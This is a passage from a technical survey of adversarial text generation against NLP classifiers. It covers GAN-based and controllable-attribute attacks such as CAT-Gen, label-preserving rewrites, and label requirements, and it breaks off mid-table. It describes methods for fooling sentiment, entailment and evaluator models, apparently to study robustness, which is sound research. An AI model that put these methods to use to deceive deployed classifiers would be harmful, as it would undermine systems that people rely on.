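A simple calculation illustrates how strong this effect can be. Suppose the task has two classes and the target model classifies the original correctly. Let $c$ be the share of generated samples whose true label differs from the original's, and let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the samples. The model's answer changes in two cases. Either the true label has changed and the model is right, which happens in a share $ca$ of samples, or the true label is the same and the model is wrong, which happens in a share $(1-c)(1-a)$. The share of "successes" that are really label changes is therefore

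$$\frac{ca}{ca + (1-c)(1-a)}$$

If one sample in ten changes its true label, 1,000 samples give the following results.

| Accuracy on the samples | Label changes counted as successes | Real errors | Share of "successes" that are label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9 | 92% |

An attack counts a false success when its generated sentence changes the true label and the model correctly predicts the new one. The more accurate the model, the larger the share of successes that are false. This share reaches one half when the label-change rate equals the model's error rate, so an attack on a model with 99% accuracy must keep label changes below 1% for most of its successes to be real.

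The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate whether or not the true label has changed. If sentences with changed labels are harder for the model, fewer of them will count as successes. The formula also treats the samples as one fixed pool, whereas the search moves outwards. Label changes probably become more common with distance, which would make the problem worse for robust models. $a$ is accuracy on generated sentences, which may be lower than accuracy on a normal test set.

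The pilot study shows a similar pattern. Its two classifiers had test accuracies of 69.6% (LSTM) and 89.0% (TreeLSTM). If one label in ten changes, as before, the formula gives 20% and 47%. Readers saw no similarity to the original in 19% and 42% of cases. The close match means little, for three reasons. The rate of one in ten is arbitrary, and readers judged similarity instead of labels. Entailment also has three classes, so when a sentence's correct label changes, a model can change its answer and still be wrong. The longer search needed for the TreeLSTM would explain the lower similarity even without this effect.

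Having people label every output would remove the false successes. In the example, that would halve the successes against the model with 90% accuracy and leave 9 of the 108 against the one with 99%. A second classifier costs less than human labelling, but if it shares the target model's weaknesses, it will discard sentences that exposed a real error. The remaining sentences would be less varied and biased towards errors that only the target model makes.

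### General weaknesses of text GANs

Some of the content may be lost because GANs generate text poorly in general. The main alternative is maximum-likelihood training, which teaches a model to give a high probability to each next word of real text. During training, the model always continues human-written text, but in use it has to continue its own output, where early mistakes can build up. Many researchers expected GANs to fix this because a GAN's generator works from its own output during training as well as in use.

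Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* that the GANs' apparent gains came from judging quality while ignoring variety. Lowering a likelihood-trained model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, can also make its sentences safer. They generated text at many temperatures and compared the models at equal variety. The likelihood-trained model beat every GAN across the whole range.

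For example, on news text the likelihood-trained model scored 0.32 for BLEU and 0.41 for Self-BLEU, which measures how much the outputs resemble each other. LeakGAN, a well-known text GAN, did worse on both, with 0.27 and 0.51. Caccia and colleagues also gave their own GAN six times as many tuning trials as the likelihood-trained model. The GAN's output became much less random as soon as GAN training began, and the best versions started with a long period of likelihood training and then changed slowly.

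*Why GANs are overkill for NLP* gives a theoretical reason. If the word "the" is too rare in generated text, a discriminator can use that to spot fakes, and the generator should then make "the" more likely. Counting words in the training data gives the same correction directly. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) prove that, for one broad family of models, a GAN that converged would reach the maximum-likelihood solution. The proof requires the discriminator to use the same features of the text as the generator, which real GANs needn't do.

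Two papers published after that of Caccia and colleagues claim that GANs can outperform likelihood training. Scialom and colleagues started both networks from T5, a pretrained language model, and sampled more cautiously during training. They report better results than likelihood training on three tasks. Their method needs a good starting model, so their results support using GAN training to refine a model that already works well.

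*InitialGAN* (Ren and Li, 2022) used no pretraining. The table gives some of the paper's results on image captions. Inverse BLEU measures how well the generated sentences cover real ones, and is high only if the generated sentences are both fluent and varied. SeqGAN learns through REINFORCE and RelGAN through Gumbel-softmax.

| Source of the text | BLEU | Self-BLEU (lower means more variety) | Inverse BLEU |
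|---|---|---|---|
| Real captions | 34.99 | 34.80 | 35.36 |
| Maximum likelihood | 32.59 | 37.15 | 32.03 |
| SeqGAN | 34.68 | 69.85 | 22.34 |
| RelGAN | 54.04 | 73.70 | 29.53 |
| InitialGAN | 34.87 | 39.06 | 33.06 |

InitialGAN has a small lead in the last column, though its captions are slightly less varied than those of the likelihood-trained model. It also hasn't passed the test that Caccia and colleagues set, because it doesn't compute word probabilities and so has no temperature to adjust. The very high Self-BLEU scores of the two older GANs are a sign of mode collapse, in which a generator covers only part of the data. Ren and Li countered it by randomly switching off parts of the generator's input, both in training and in use. This slowed training, but without it InitialGAN's Self-BLEU rose to 71.88.

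In an attack that pairs a generator with an inverter, mode collapse could cause a loss of content as well as variety. If the generator can't produce anything like the original sentence, any point the inverter returns will decode to a sentence about something else. This is an inference, because the GANs in these comparisons generate text from scratch, and most of them choose words directly instead of producing codes for a decoder.

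Small training sets probably add to the problem, since a generator can hardly preserve a subject that rarely appears in its training data. de Rosa and Papa describe large datasets, including a caption dataset with over a million entries and a set of 233 million Amazon reviews. But Ren and Li trained on 50,000 captions and 200,000 news sentences, and they say slow training is one of the main obstacles to using more. Training is slow because the generator has to produce words one at a time, whereas in likelihood training the computer can process a whole sentence at once.

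Losing one detail matters more in a short sentence. Zhao and colleagues trained on sentences of at most ten words, which typically contain one person, one action and perhaps a place. Replacing the action in "The man is walking his dog" leaves only the man. A longer text would keep more of its content after a change of that size, but the decoder would have more to reconstruct and more chances to make mistakes.

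## How does a controllable attribute limit what the generator changes?

The GAN attacks largely leave to chance what the generator changes in a sentence. A controllable attribute lets the attacker choose this beforehand. It is a property of the text, such as the tense of the verb or the kind of product under review, that the generator should change while keeping the rest. If the attribute has no bearing on the correct label, that label should stay the same even when many words change. Wang and colleagues built their attack, CAT-Gen, on this argument. They took the technique from controlled text generation, where researchers wanted to steer what a model writes and were not trying to fool a target model.

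### Changing one property and keeping the rest

*Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) splits the latent code of a variational autoencoder into $c$, which holds the attribute, such as positive or negative sentiment, and $z$, which should hold everything else. The decoder generates a sentence from both, so changing $c$ while keeping $z$ fixed should change only the sentiment.

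An ordinary autoencoder doesn't enforce this division of labour, so they added two losses:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_D(c \mid \tilde G(z,c))\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_E(z \mid \tilde G(z,c))\big]$$

Here $\tilde G(z,c)$ is the generated sentence, with each word replaced by a weighted mix of possible words so that gradients can pass through. In the first loss, $q_D$ is an attribute classifier, and the loss is small when the classifier predicts the intended sentiment. In the second, $q_E$ is the autoencoder's encoder, and the loss is small when it can recover $z$ from the new sentence. The second loss would be large if the decoder changed the subject along with the sentiment.

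With both losses, the generator produced one pair of sentences from the same $z$, "the film is strictly routine!" and "the film is full of imagination." Without the second loss, one pair was "the acting is bad." and "the movie is so much fun." Hu and colleagues show this effect only through examples, but they did measure sentiment with a separate classifier, which found the intended sentiment in 85.1% of 30,000 generated sentences. Each attribute has its own classifier, which can learn from its own labelled data, so the same sentences don't need labels for both sentiment and tense.

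These pairs came from random codes. Rewriting an existing sentence is harder, as Logeswaran, Lee and Bengio (2018) found in *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls*. They had three models rewrite 100 sentences with the opposite sentiment and asked people whether each rewrite had the same content as its original. People said yes for 6.9% of the rewrites from Hu and colleagues' model, 22.0% from an earlier style-transfer model, and 55.1% from Logeswaran and colleagues' new model. Given a complaint that the people behind the counter weren't friendly, Hu and colleagues' model produced a remark about food that wasn't fresh, while the new model produced "the people at the counter were very friendly and helpful."

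Their model learns to undo its own changes. It rewrites a sentence $x$ as $y$, encodes both, and builds a mixed code that takes each number at random from one or the other. The decoder must then rebuild $x$:

$$-\log p_G\big(x \mid g \odot z_x + (1-g) \odot z_y,\; l\big)$$

where $z_x$ and $z_y$ are the two codes, $g$ is a vector of random zeros and ones, and $l$ is the original attribute label. If the rewrite has dropped the people at the counter, the numbers from $z_y$ are no help in restoring them. Using only $z_x$ would let the model get by with copying, and using only $z_y$ would mislead it early in training, when its rewrites are still poor.

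The model also has a GAN discriminator, which receives a sentence and an attribute label. It learns to reject generated sentences and also real sentences with the wrong label. A GAN can therefore be part of a system that preserves content, if another loss ties the output to its source.

### The three stages of CAT-Gen

An attack on a sentiment classifier can't use sentiment as its attribute, because changing the sentiment would change the correct label. CAT-Gen changes the product category of a review instead. It consists of a recurrent encoder and decoder guided by an attribute classifier, and it isn't a GAN. The attribute classifier learns the categories from real reviews and then stays fixed, unlike a GAN's discriminator.

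In the first stage, the model learns to copy. The encoder turns a review $s_a$ of category $a$ into a code $z$, and a small network called the projector turns the category into a vector $c$ of 256 numbers. The decoder learns to reproduce the review from both by minimising

$$\ell_{c,z} = -\sum_{t} \log p(s_a^t \mid s_a^{<t};\, c, z)$$

where $s_a^t$ is the review's $t$-th word and $s_a^{<t}$ stands for the words before it.

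The second stage teaches the decoder to change the category. It receives the same $z$ but the vector $c'$ of a different category, and its loss is

$$\ell_{c',z} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_A(c' \mid D_\tau(c', z))\big]$$

Here $D_\tau$ is the decoder's softened output at temperature $\tau$, and $q_A$ is the probability that the attribute classifier assigns to the new category. This loss is the first loss of Hu and colleagues, with product category in place of sentiment.

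Wang and colleagues rely on the copying loss to keep the meaning similar, but as printed, that loss covers only the case in which the category stays the same. They describe no counterpart to the loss that recovers $z$ or to the reconstruction from the rewrite. The second-stage loss is therefore just as low for a phone review unrelated to the original as for one that keeps all of the original's other content.

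It was also hard to make the decoder change anything. Training could be unstable, and the output sometimes repeated the input. A small projector was among the settings that helped, as was a dropout rate of 0.5 on the sentence codes, which randomly switches off half of each code during training. Dropout discourages copying by removing information about the original, so it may also remove some of the content that the attack should keep.

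The third stage brings in the target model. For each review, the program writes a version for every other category and picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \neq a}\Big[-\sum_y y \log p(y \mid s_{a'})\Big]$$

where $p(y \mid s_{a'})$ is the target model's probability for label $y$, and $y$ in front of the logarithm is 1 for the original review's label and 0 for the other. The sum is large when the model is confident in the wrong label. With ten categories, the search needs nine queries per review, compared with hundreds or thousands for the latent-space attack.

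The paper illustrates this with a positive review of a game that the customer "will play for hours". In the CD version, the customer plays a CD for hours, and in the kitchenware version, the customer plays a pan for hours. If the target model gives "positive" a probability of 0.4 for the CD version and 0.2 for the pan version, the losses are 0.92 and 1.61, and the program picks the pan version because its loss is higher. The formula has no term for whether a review makes sense.

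### The Amazon experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon reviews of at most 25 words or punctuation marks, in ten categories. They attacked a convolutional sentiment classifier that had 91.9% accuracy on ordinary reviews. For comparison, they also ran TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues.

| Measure | TextFooler | Genetic attack | CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
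| BLEU-4 against the original review | 68.9 | 64.3 | 38.8 |
| Perplexity, model trained on Google Billion Words | 1,853.7 | 964.3 | 729.5 |
| Perplexity, model trained on WikiText-103 | 1,805.4 | 1,188.5 | 868.7 |
| Perplexity, model trained on WMT news | 336.7 | 479.9 | 358.9 |
| Successful attacks that fail after retraining | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| Successful attacks that fail on an LSTM classifier | 85.6% | 80.5% | 51.5% |

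The low BLEU score shows only that CAT-Gen rewrites more of each review, and the perplexity scores come from language models that weren't trained on product reviews.

As the last two rows show, the same kind of classifier, retrained from scratch, correctly handled most of the word-substitution attacks, so those attacks had exploited quirks of one training run. About half of CAT-Gen's attacks still worked, both on the retrained classifier and on one with a different design. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CAT-Gen's attacks are more natural and meaningful.

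They then added each attack's examples to the training data and tested the new classifiers on 1,000 held-out successful attacks of each kind.

| Added to the training data | Ordinary reviews | TextFooler attacks | Genetic attacks | CAT-Gen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 91.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler examples | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
| Genetic examples | 92.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
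| CAT-Gen examples | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

Training on CAT-Gen examples raised accuracy on held-out CAT-Gen examples from 49.3% to 92.5%, but hardly changed accuracy on the other two attacks. Training on word-substitution examples gave little protection against CAT-Gen. The two kinds of attack evidently produce different errors or different text, so a developer who wants protection against both would have to train on both.

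### Does the sentiment survive?

In all these figures, a rewrite counts as a successful attack if the classifier's answer differs from the original review's label. The figures are meaningful only if the rewrite still deserves that label. Wang and colleagues call their attributes "label-invariant by definition" and report no check by human readers. The table shows the most important part of each of the three successful attacks printed in the paper.

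| Change of category | Original | Rewrite | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to phone | only switched because i got tired of the same old knife | only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle | positive to negative |
| Book to kitchen | lacking in good directions | covered in good directions | negative to positive |
| Movie to clothing | not as predictable as some | not as predictable as pictured | positive to negative |

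The first rewrite calls the phone case "amazing", so most readers would probably still take it as positive. But replacing "switched" with "problem" has nothing to do with phones. "Problem" is common in complaints and may have misled the classifier. One could test this by changing only the products and keeping "switched". If the classifier then labeled the text correctly, the change of category didn't cause the error.

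In the second example, a complaint has become something like praise. The review still begins "not as helpful as i wanted", so its sentiment is now mixed, and a classifier that labels it "positive" is not clearly wrong.

The third shows a difficulty that would remain even if the decoder changed only the product. Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, an early paper on classifying reviews, pointed out that "unpredictable" is bad for a car's steering but can be good for a film's plot. Similarly, calling a mystery "not as predictable as some" praises it, while calling clothing "not as predictable as pictured" suggests that it didn't match its photograph.

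Turney's example is one of many. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016) built separate word lists for 250 Reddit communities and found that the sentiment of words varies drastically between them. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2020, a different team from CAT-Gen's) looked for such words in reviews of household appliances. "Crush" is negative in a general word list but positive for a blender, and "cold" is positive for a fridge. Two experts checked the program's top 20 candidates for each product and confirmed 15 for blenders and 12 each for fridges and washing machines. Correcting the sentiment of such words raised a simple word-counting classifier's accuracy from 61% to 79%, measured only on sentences that contained at least one candidate word. The method assumes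 that most words keep their sentiment across products, and its success suggests that they do. Changing the category should therefore leave most reviews correctly labeled but reverse the sentiment of some.

Some reversals are enough to cast doubt on the results, because the attack looks for them. Wang and colleagues plot the classifier's accuracy on all rewrites, successful or not. Accuracy falls as the search covers more categories, but the plot's scale ends at about 78%, so the classifier still gave more than three quarters of the rewrites their original label. Now suppose that the classifier is as good on rewrites as on ordinary reviews, and that a share $c$ of the chosen rewrites has really changed sentiment. Measured against the old labels, its accuracy is

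$$0.919\,(1-c) + 0.081\,c$$

which comes to 78% when $c$ is 0.17. If each version of a review had only a 2% chance of reversing the sentiment, independently of the others, about 17% of reviews would have at least one reversed version among the nine. A good classifier would give that version the new, correct label, and the third stage would then tend to pick it. Reversals at this low rate could produce the whole drop without any weakness in the classifier.

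That is only a calculation, but Roth and colleagues observed a similar effect when they attacked classifiers of financial news. In a small human check, their paraphrasing model kept the correct label in every case before they trained it to attack, but in only 59% of cases afterwards, even though the reward included checks on meaning. Training made the attack more successful against the classifier, but much of that gain came from paraphrases that no longer kept the correct label.

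Changed labels would also explain why CAT-Gen's attacks still work after retraining. Any competent classifier will label a review negative if it has become negative, however often the classifier is retrained. If retraining corrects the classifier on 84.7% of CAT-Gen's genuine attacks, as it did for TextFooler, and 8.1% of the reversed reviews get their old label by mistake, the observed 49.3% would mean that 46% of the "successful" attacks had changed sentiment. The same calculation for the LSTM gives 44%. Garbled reviews are another possible explanation, since two classifiers that have to guess will agree about half the time. Or Wang and colleagues may be right that a new topic exposes errors many classifiers share. Having people label a few hundred of the attacks would do much to settle the question.

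The gain from adversarial training is open to doubt for a related reason. The original classifier got every review in the held-out set "wrong", so a new classifier could score well by recognising CAT-Gen's style and reversing the old answers. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews wouldn't suffer, because people don't write in that style. Testing it on rewrites that had failed to fool the original classifier would reveal this, since reversing the old answers there would be wrong, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

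CAT-Gen's one safeguard against changing the sentiment is to train the attribute classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each category, so the classifier can't use sentiment to predict the category. This removes an incentive for the decoder to change the sentiment, but it doesn't penalise the decoder for doing so. It also doesn't help with words like "crush", whose sentiment depends on the product. For example, "it crushes everything I put in it" is praise for a blender and a complaint about a phone case.

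The attribute also limits the changes less strictly than intended. "Switched" became "problem" although the category didn't require it. The clothing review still ends with a plan to "read the rest of the series", which the change of category should have removed. Even so, the outputs keep more of their originals than the two GAN outputs that Wang and colleagues show for comparison. Whether this holds in general is unknown, because those two come from a different dataset and nobody has compared the methods on the same sentences.

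### Choosing an attribute

To suit an attack, an attribute should meet four conditions:

- Changing it leaves the correct label of each individual sentence the same. It isn't enough that attribute and label are unrelated on average.
- A classifier can recognise it from the text, which requires an auxiliary dataset with labels for the attribute.
- It has enough values to search, since CAT-Gen's attacks became stronger with every category added.
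- The rest of the sentence still makes sense with the new value. A game and a CD can both be played for hours, but a pan can't.

Whether an attribute meets the first condition depends on the task. Wang and colleagues suggest using demographic attributes to test fairness. In toxic comment detection, swapping the identity group that a comment mentions can reveal real errors. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, though both are harmless. But they also warn of "asymmetric counterfactuals", in which the swap changes the correct answer, as when "That's so gay", a common insult, becomes "That's so straight", which is not an insult.

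As a partial remedy, Garg and colleagues suggest concentrating on harmless comments. Most identity swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, but in a toxic comment that attacks one group, most swaps remove the attack. Identity is therefore a usable attribute for finding harmless comments that a classifier wrongly flags, but a bad choice for finding toxic ones that it misses.

Tense is a better choice for this task because "You are an idiot" and "You were an idiot" are both insults. Logeswaran and colleagues changed the tense of sentences with 98% accuracy, according to an automatic tool. But there are only three tenses, and changing the tense alters little else, so the attack may find few errors. Tense would also be a poor choice for entailment. If the premise is that a man is walking, "a man is walking" must be true, but "a man will walk" need not be.

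For some tasks, the label depends partly on how well the text is written. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) studies attacks on programs that grade generated text. Human annotators judged 65% of TextFooler's rewrites of good responses to be bad, so a program that gave these rewrites lower grades was often right. CAT-Gen would have the same problem on this task whenever its rewrites were clumsy, whichever attribute it changed.

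### Testing whether the label survives

Later work has begun to check Wang and colleagues' assumption. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, three of whom had worked on CAT-Gen, gave a large language model instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". They used only comments that people had rated harmless, because many toxic comments are toxic only because of a slur, and removing the slur changes the label. Three of the authors then rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. Of 191 rewrites, 96.3% kept the correct label, but only 71.1% removed every reference to Islam. When fluency and similarity of meaning were also counted, 62.3% were good enough to use.

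The high share of preserved labels supports the idea behind CAT-Gen, but Fryer and colleagues worked under easier conditions. They excluded the comments whose labels were most likely to change, and they used automatic quality measures to pick the best of up to 16 rewrites. These measures did not reward rewrites for misleading a classifier.

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (January 2026) tests each value of the attribute separately. The attribute is the persuasion technique used to phrase a claim, such as repetition, and the label is whether the claim is true. An annotator judged 30 rewritten claims for each of 23 techniques. The researchers dropped eight techniques that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. The other 15 preserved it in 90.2% of cases, and most of the failures were claims that had become too unclear to judge. With 30 claims per technique,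 a measured rate of 80% could easily be off by seven points, and the 90.2% is probably a little high because the researchers used the same claims to choose which techniques to keep. Still, a similar check of CAT-Gen's ten categories would have needed only 300 reviews.

Researchers also run such checks on attacks that don't use a controllable attribute. For *EST-PRM* (2026), a study of models that grade the steps of mathematical reasoning, three experts read 500 altered solutions without knowing which attack had produced them. When the attack padded a solution with extra steps, the final answer stayed the same in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning stayed valid in 96.4%. The researchers left the invalid solutions out of their results.

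Wang and colleagues hoped that a future model would find suitable attributes automatically instead of using a hand-written list. Such a search would need a label check even more than CAT-Gen does. Sentiment is the property that most reliably changes a sentiment classifier's prediction, so a program that selected attributes only for changing predictions would probably find sentiment first.

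## What labels does each method need, and what works when labels are scarce?

Checking labels takes human time, and so does labeling a generator's training data. The three main generator attacks need very different numbers of labels. The table gives the numbers used in their sentiment and entailment experiments.

| Attack | Task labels | Attribute labels | Paired sentences | Access to the target model |
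|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | none | none | none | its answers |
| Ren and colleagues | about 8,500 (Rotten Tomatoes) or 20,000 (IMDB) for training, none for generating new texts | none | none | full access during training, none afterwards |
| Wang and colleagues (CAT-Gen) | 160,000 for the target model, plus one for every review attacked | 600,000, or 60,000 for each of ten categories | none | its confidence in each label |

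None of them needs paired sentences, whereas Vijayaraghavan and Roy trained their generator on five million pairs of paraphrases.

Zhao and colleagues' method needs no labels because its search checks only whether the target model's answer has changed. Someone still has to label the outputs to find out which are real errors.

Ren and colleagues use class labels to train the generator, the discriminators and the target model. Each generated text then comes with a label, but the label was wrong for about a quarter of the texts they checked. They argue that an unrestricted attack is better than a paired one when data is limited. A paired attack on 8,500 reviews can yield many adversarial examples only if the attack term has a large weight, which makes the text less fluent. An unrestricted attack can use a small weight and generate more texts. However, they always trained on the full dataset,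 so they didn't test the method with only a few hundred labelled reviews. With so few real reviews, each discriminator might memorise them.

CAT-Gen needs more labels than the table shows. Wang and colleagues balanced the 600,000 category-labelled reviews by sentiment, so they needed sentiment labels for those too. Amazon reviews come with star ratings, which presumably supplied these labels without extra annotation, but most text has no such rating.

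### The case for attributes

A project can have few task labels, such as whether a review is positive, but many attribute labels, such as the product category. Shops file reviews by product, news sites date their articles, and forums record where each comment appeared. An attacker can learn such an attribute from an auxiliary dataset that has no task labels. Known attacks, meaning sentences that people wrote to fool a model, can be scarce even when both kinds of label are plentiful.

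The closest test of this argument comes from work on training data. In *DoCoGen*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2022) rewrote reviews to change their domain, for example from kitchenware to electronics, while keeping the sentiment. They trained the generator on text with known domains but no sentiment labels. They chose to control the domain partly because controlling the task label is hard when labelled data is scarce.

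Their program first masks the words that are typical of the old domain. For a word $w$, an old domain $\mathcal{D}$ and a new domain $\mathcal{D}'$, the masking score is

$$m(w,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}') = \rho(w,\mathcal{D}) - \rho(w,\mathcal{D}'), \qquad \rho(w,\mathcal{D}) = P(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\left(1-\frac{H(D\mid w)}{\log N}\right)$$

where $P(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability that a text containing $w$ comes from $\mathcal{D}$, and $N$ is the number of domains. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the word is spread over the domains, so a word that is equally common everywhere scores zero. The program masks words above a threshold, which is 0.08 in the paper's illustration. With four domains and made-up probabilities, the scores for a move from kitchenware to electronics might look like this:

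| Word | Probability of kitchenware | Probability of each other domain | Score | Masked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.73 | yes |
| bent | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.19 | yes |
| poor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | no |

The pretrained language model T5 then writes the new review from the remaining words and a vector for the new domain. It can use only words from the original or words typical of the new domain. During training, it rebuilds real reviews from their masked versions, so it needs no paired sentences. A separate classifier discards any rewrite that doesn't appear to belong to the new domain.

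In the paper's example, a complaint about a knife with a slightly bent blade became a complaint about an iPod that was "slightly flimsy". The words "poor" and "however" were not masked, and they suggested that something negative should follow. But the generator receives no sentiment label, so if "bent" had been the only negative word, the generator could have replaced it with one that wasn't negative.

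Calderon and colleagues tested the rewrites as extra training data in 20 set-ups for classifying sentiment and 78 for recognising a speaker's intent, each with only a handful of labelled examples from one domain. They report better results than strong alternatives, which supports the idea that plentiful domain labels can partly make up for scarce task labels.

The result doesn't carry over directly to attacks. If 2% of the rewrites reverse the sentiment, 2% of the extra training data has a wrong label, and a classifier can usually tolerate that. An attack would select for the reversed rewrites, so the same 2% could affect far more reviews, as in the calculation for CAT-Gen.

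### An example with 500 task labels

Suppose a shop has 600,000 reviews filed under ten product categories, and people have marked 500 of them as positive or negative. The shop wants to use CAT-Gen to test its sentiment classifier.

| Step | Labels needed | Possible with 500 task labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the category classifier | categories | yes |
| Train the generator to copy reviews and change their category | categories | yes |
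| Balance the category data by sentiment | sentiment of all 600,000 reviews | only with guessed labels |
| Train the sentiment classifier | sentiment | yes, but it will probably be weak |
| Search for attacks | sentiment of each review attacked | for at most 500 reviews |
| Check validity | human labels for the outputs | yes, if people label a few more texts |

Without balanced data, the generator may learn to change the sentiment along with the category. Using the shop's sentiment classifier to guess the missing labels works badly. Take a category with 800 positive and 200 negative reviews, and a classifier that is right 80% of the time on both. It will label 680 reviews positive, 640 of them correctly, and 320 negative, 160 of them correctly. If the shop then draws equal numbers from the two groups, about 72% of the selected reviews will still be positive, down only slightly from 80%. The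 shop can still use the 500 human labels to detect a severe imbalance. With 50 per category, the estimated share of positive reviews would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

The search for attacks is limited by how many labelled reviews are available to attack. The classifier will probably do unusually well on reviews it trained on, so the shop might train it on 250 of the labelled reviews and attack the other 250. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, at most about 22% of the chosen rewrites fooled the classifier. At that rate, the shop would get at most 55 successful attacks. Its weaker classifier would misclassify more of the rewrites, but also more of the original reviews. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 successful attacks for each test set alone, which would take at least 4,500 labelled reviews at the same rate.

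The shop could attack all 600,000 reviews by using the classifier's own answers in place of the missing labels. But when the classifier is wrong about the original review, the search will look for a rewrite that the classifier gets right and count that as a success. If the classifier is 80% accurate, this affects one review in five.

Labelling the outputs may be a better use of limited human time. If a review and its rewrite have the same sentiment but the classifier gives them different answers, it must be wrong about one of them. The shop could collect pairs with different answers from its unlabelled reviews and their rewrites, then have people label both texts. With 500 more labels, it could check 250 pairs and learn which answers were wrong and how often the rewriting changed the sentiment. Wang and colleagues didn't test CAT-Gen this way.

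### Generators that learn from labelled text

*AutoCAD* doesn't need paired sentences, but it still needs task labels. It writes counterfactuals, which are versions of a sentence edited to change the correct label. Given the premise that men are riding bicycles in a line, it changed "The men riding together" to "The men riding horses", which changed the correct label from entailment to contradiction.

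Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, first trained a classifier on the labelled data and used its gradients to find the words that most affected its answer. T5 then learned to fill in those words when given a label. Let $z$ be the masked words, $x-z$ the rest of the text, and $y$ the correct label. The training loss is

$$-\sum_t \log P(z_t\mid z_{<t},x-z,y) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{\hat y\ne y}\sum_t\log\big(1-P(z_t\mid z_{<t},x-z,\hat y)\big)$$

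The left part teaches T5 to restore the original words when it receives the correct label. The right part penalises it for restoring them when it receives another label, and $\alpha$ controls the weight of this penalty. For example, if T5 gives "together" a probability of 0.9 when the label is "contradiction", the penalty before weighting is 2.3. If the probability is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1. In the entailment experiment, adding this penalty raised the share of rewrites with a changed label from 42.2% to 68.6%. The classifier then discarded rewrites that it didn't assign to the intended class.

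Wen and colleagues trained on 8,544 film-review examples and 20,000 entailment examples. Adding the counterfactuals raised the average accuracy of the smallest of their four classifiers from 60.4% to 68.4% on six other entailment test sets, and from 86.4% to 90.0% on four other sentiment test sets. They tested the method only as data augmentation. An attack would have to keep the rewrites that fool the classifier, but their filter removes these. With 500 labels, the classifier that picks the words and filters the rewrites would also be less reliable.

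Li and colleagues trained a category-conditioned GAN, FA-GAN, on very little data. In five of their six datasets, including the smallest, the category is sentiment, which is also the task label. FA-GAN therefore controls the property that CAT-Gen is designed to preserve.

Li and colleagues' smallest training set had 100 positive and 100 negative film reviews of at most ten words. Adding FA-GAN's sentences raised a classifier's accuracy from 59.74% to 62.32%, averaged over ten runs. The test set had only 200 reviews, so the gain is about five more correct answers. EDA, which makes simple edits such as swapping words or replacing them with synonyms, reached 61.82%, one correct answer fewer than FA-GAN. The significance test covers variation between training runs but not between test sets, because every run used the same test reviews. The experiment also used 200 labelled reviews for validation,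 as many as for training.

With 1,636 training reviews instead of 200, FA-GAN's gain was 1.75 points and EDA slightly lowered accuracy. Augmentation evidently helped more when labels were scarce, but on the smallest dataset most of that benefit didn't require a GAN. Li and colleagues didn't test FA-GAN as an attack or have people check whether the generated sentences had the intended labels. One of the sentences intended to be positive, "clooney 's just delivers the positives", is hard to judge.

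FA-GAN needs a category label for every training sentence, whereas a semi-supervised GAN can also learn from unlabelled text. Its discriminator usually has one class for each task label and an extra class for generated data. It is trained to put labelled sentences in their own classes and to keep unlabelled real sentences out of the extra class. The purpose is normally to train the discriminator as a classifier, so good classification wouldn't show that the generator writes valid adversarial examples. Ren and colleagues could use the same idea to train their discriminators with fewer labels, but the version they tested needs full class labels.

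### Learning from known attacks

If people have already written some attacks, a generator can imitate them. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested this on entailment and hate speech. Their entailment data came from a project in which people wrote hypotheses over three rounds to fool a classifier. The generator learned from the 16,900 hypotheses of round 1. The researchers then tested whether its sentences helped a BERT classifier resist the human attacks of rounds 2 and 3.

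In direct imitation, T5 receives a premise and a label and learns to write the human attacker's hypothesis. Another method, Imitation + Controlled Exploration (ICE), also uses a small classifier to steer the text towards the correct label. Before each new word, it adjusts the generator to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\big(C(S(x_i,a_g)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(a_g,x_o)$$

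where $x_i$ is the premise, $a_g$ is the hypothesis so far, $x_o$ is the human-written hypothesis and $y$ is its label. $S$ gives the generator's internal state, and the small classifier $C$ predicts the label from it. The part weighted by $\lambda$ keeps the output close to the human version.

Human attacks are hard for a small classifier to label, so Sinha and colleagues trained it on the attacks they later used as starting points. The output therefore largely recombines those attacks. For example, ICE produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one hypothesis about population growth in Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort.

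The table shows the BERT classifier's accuracy after training on each kind of generated sentence. All versions had already trained on the human attacks from round 1. CT-GAN is a GAN that generates a hypothesis for a given premise.

| Added training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Generated sentences with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | – |
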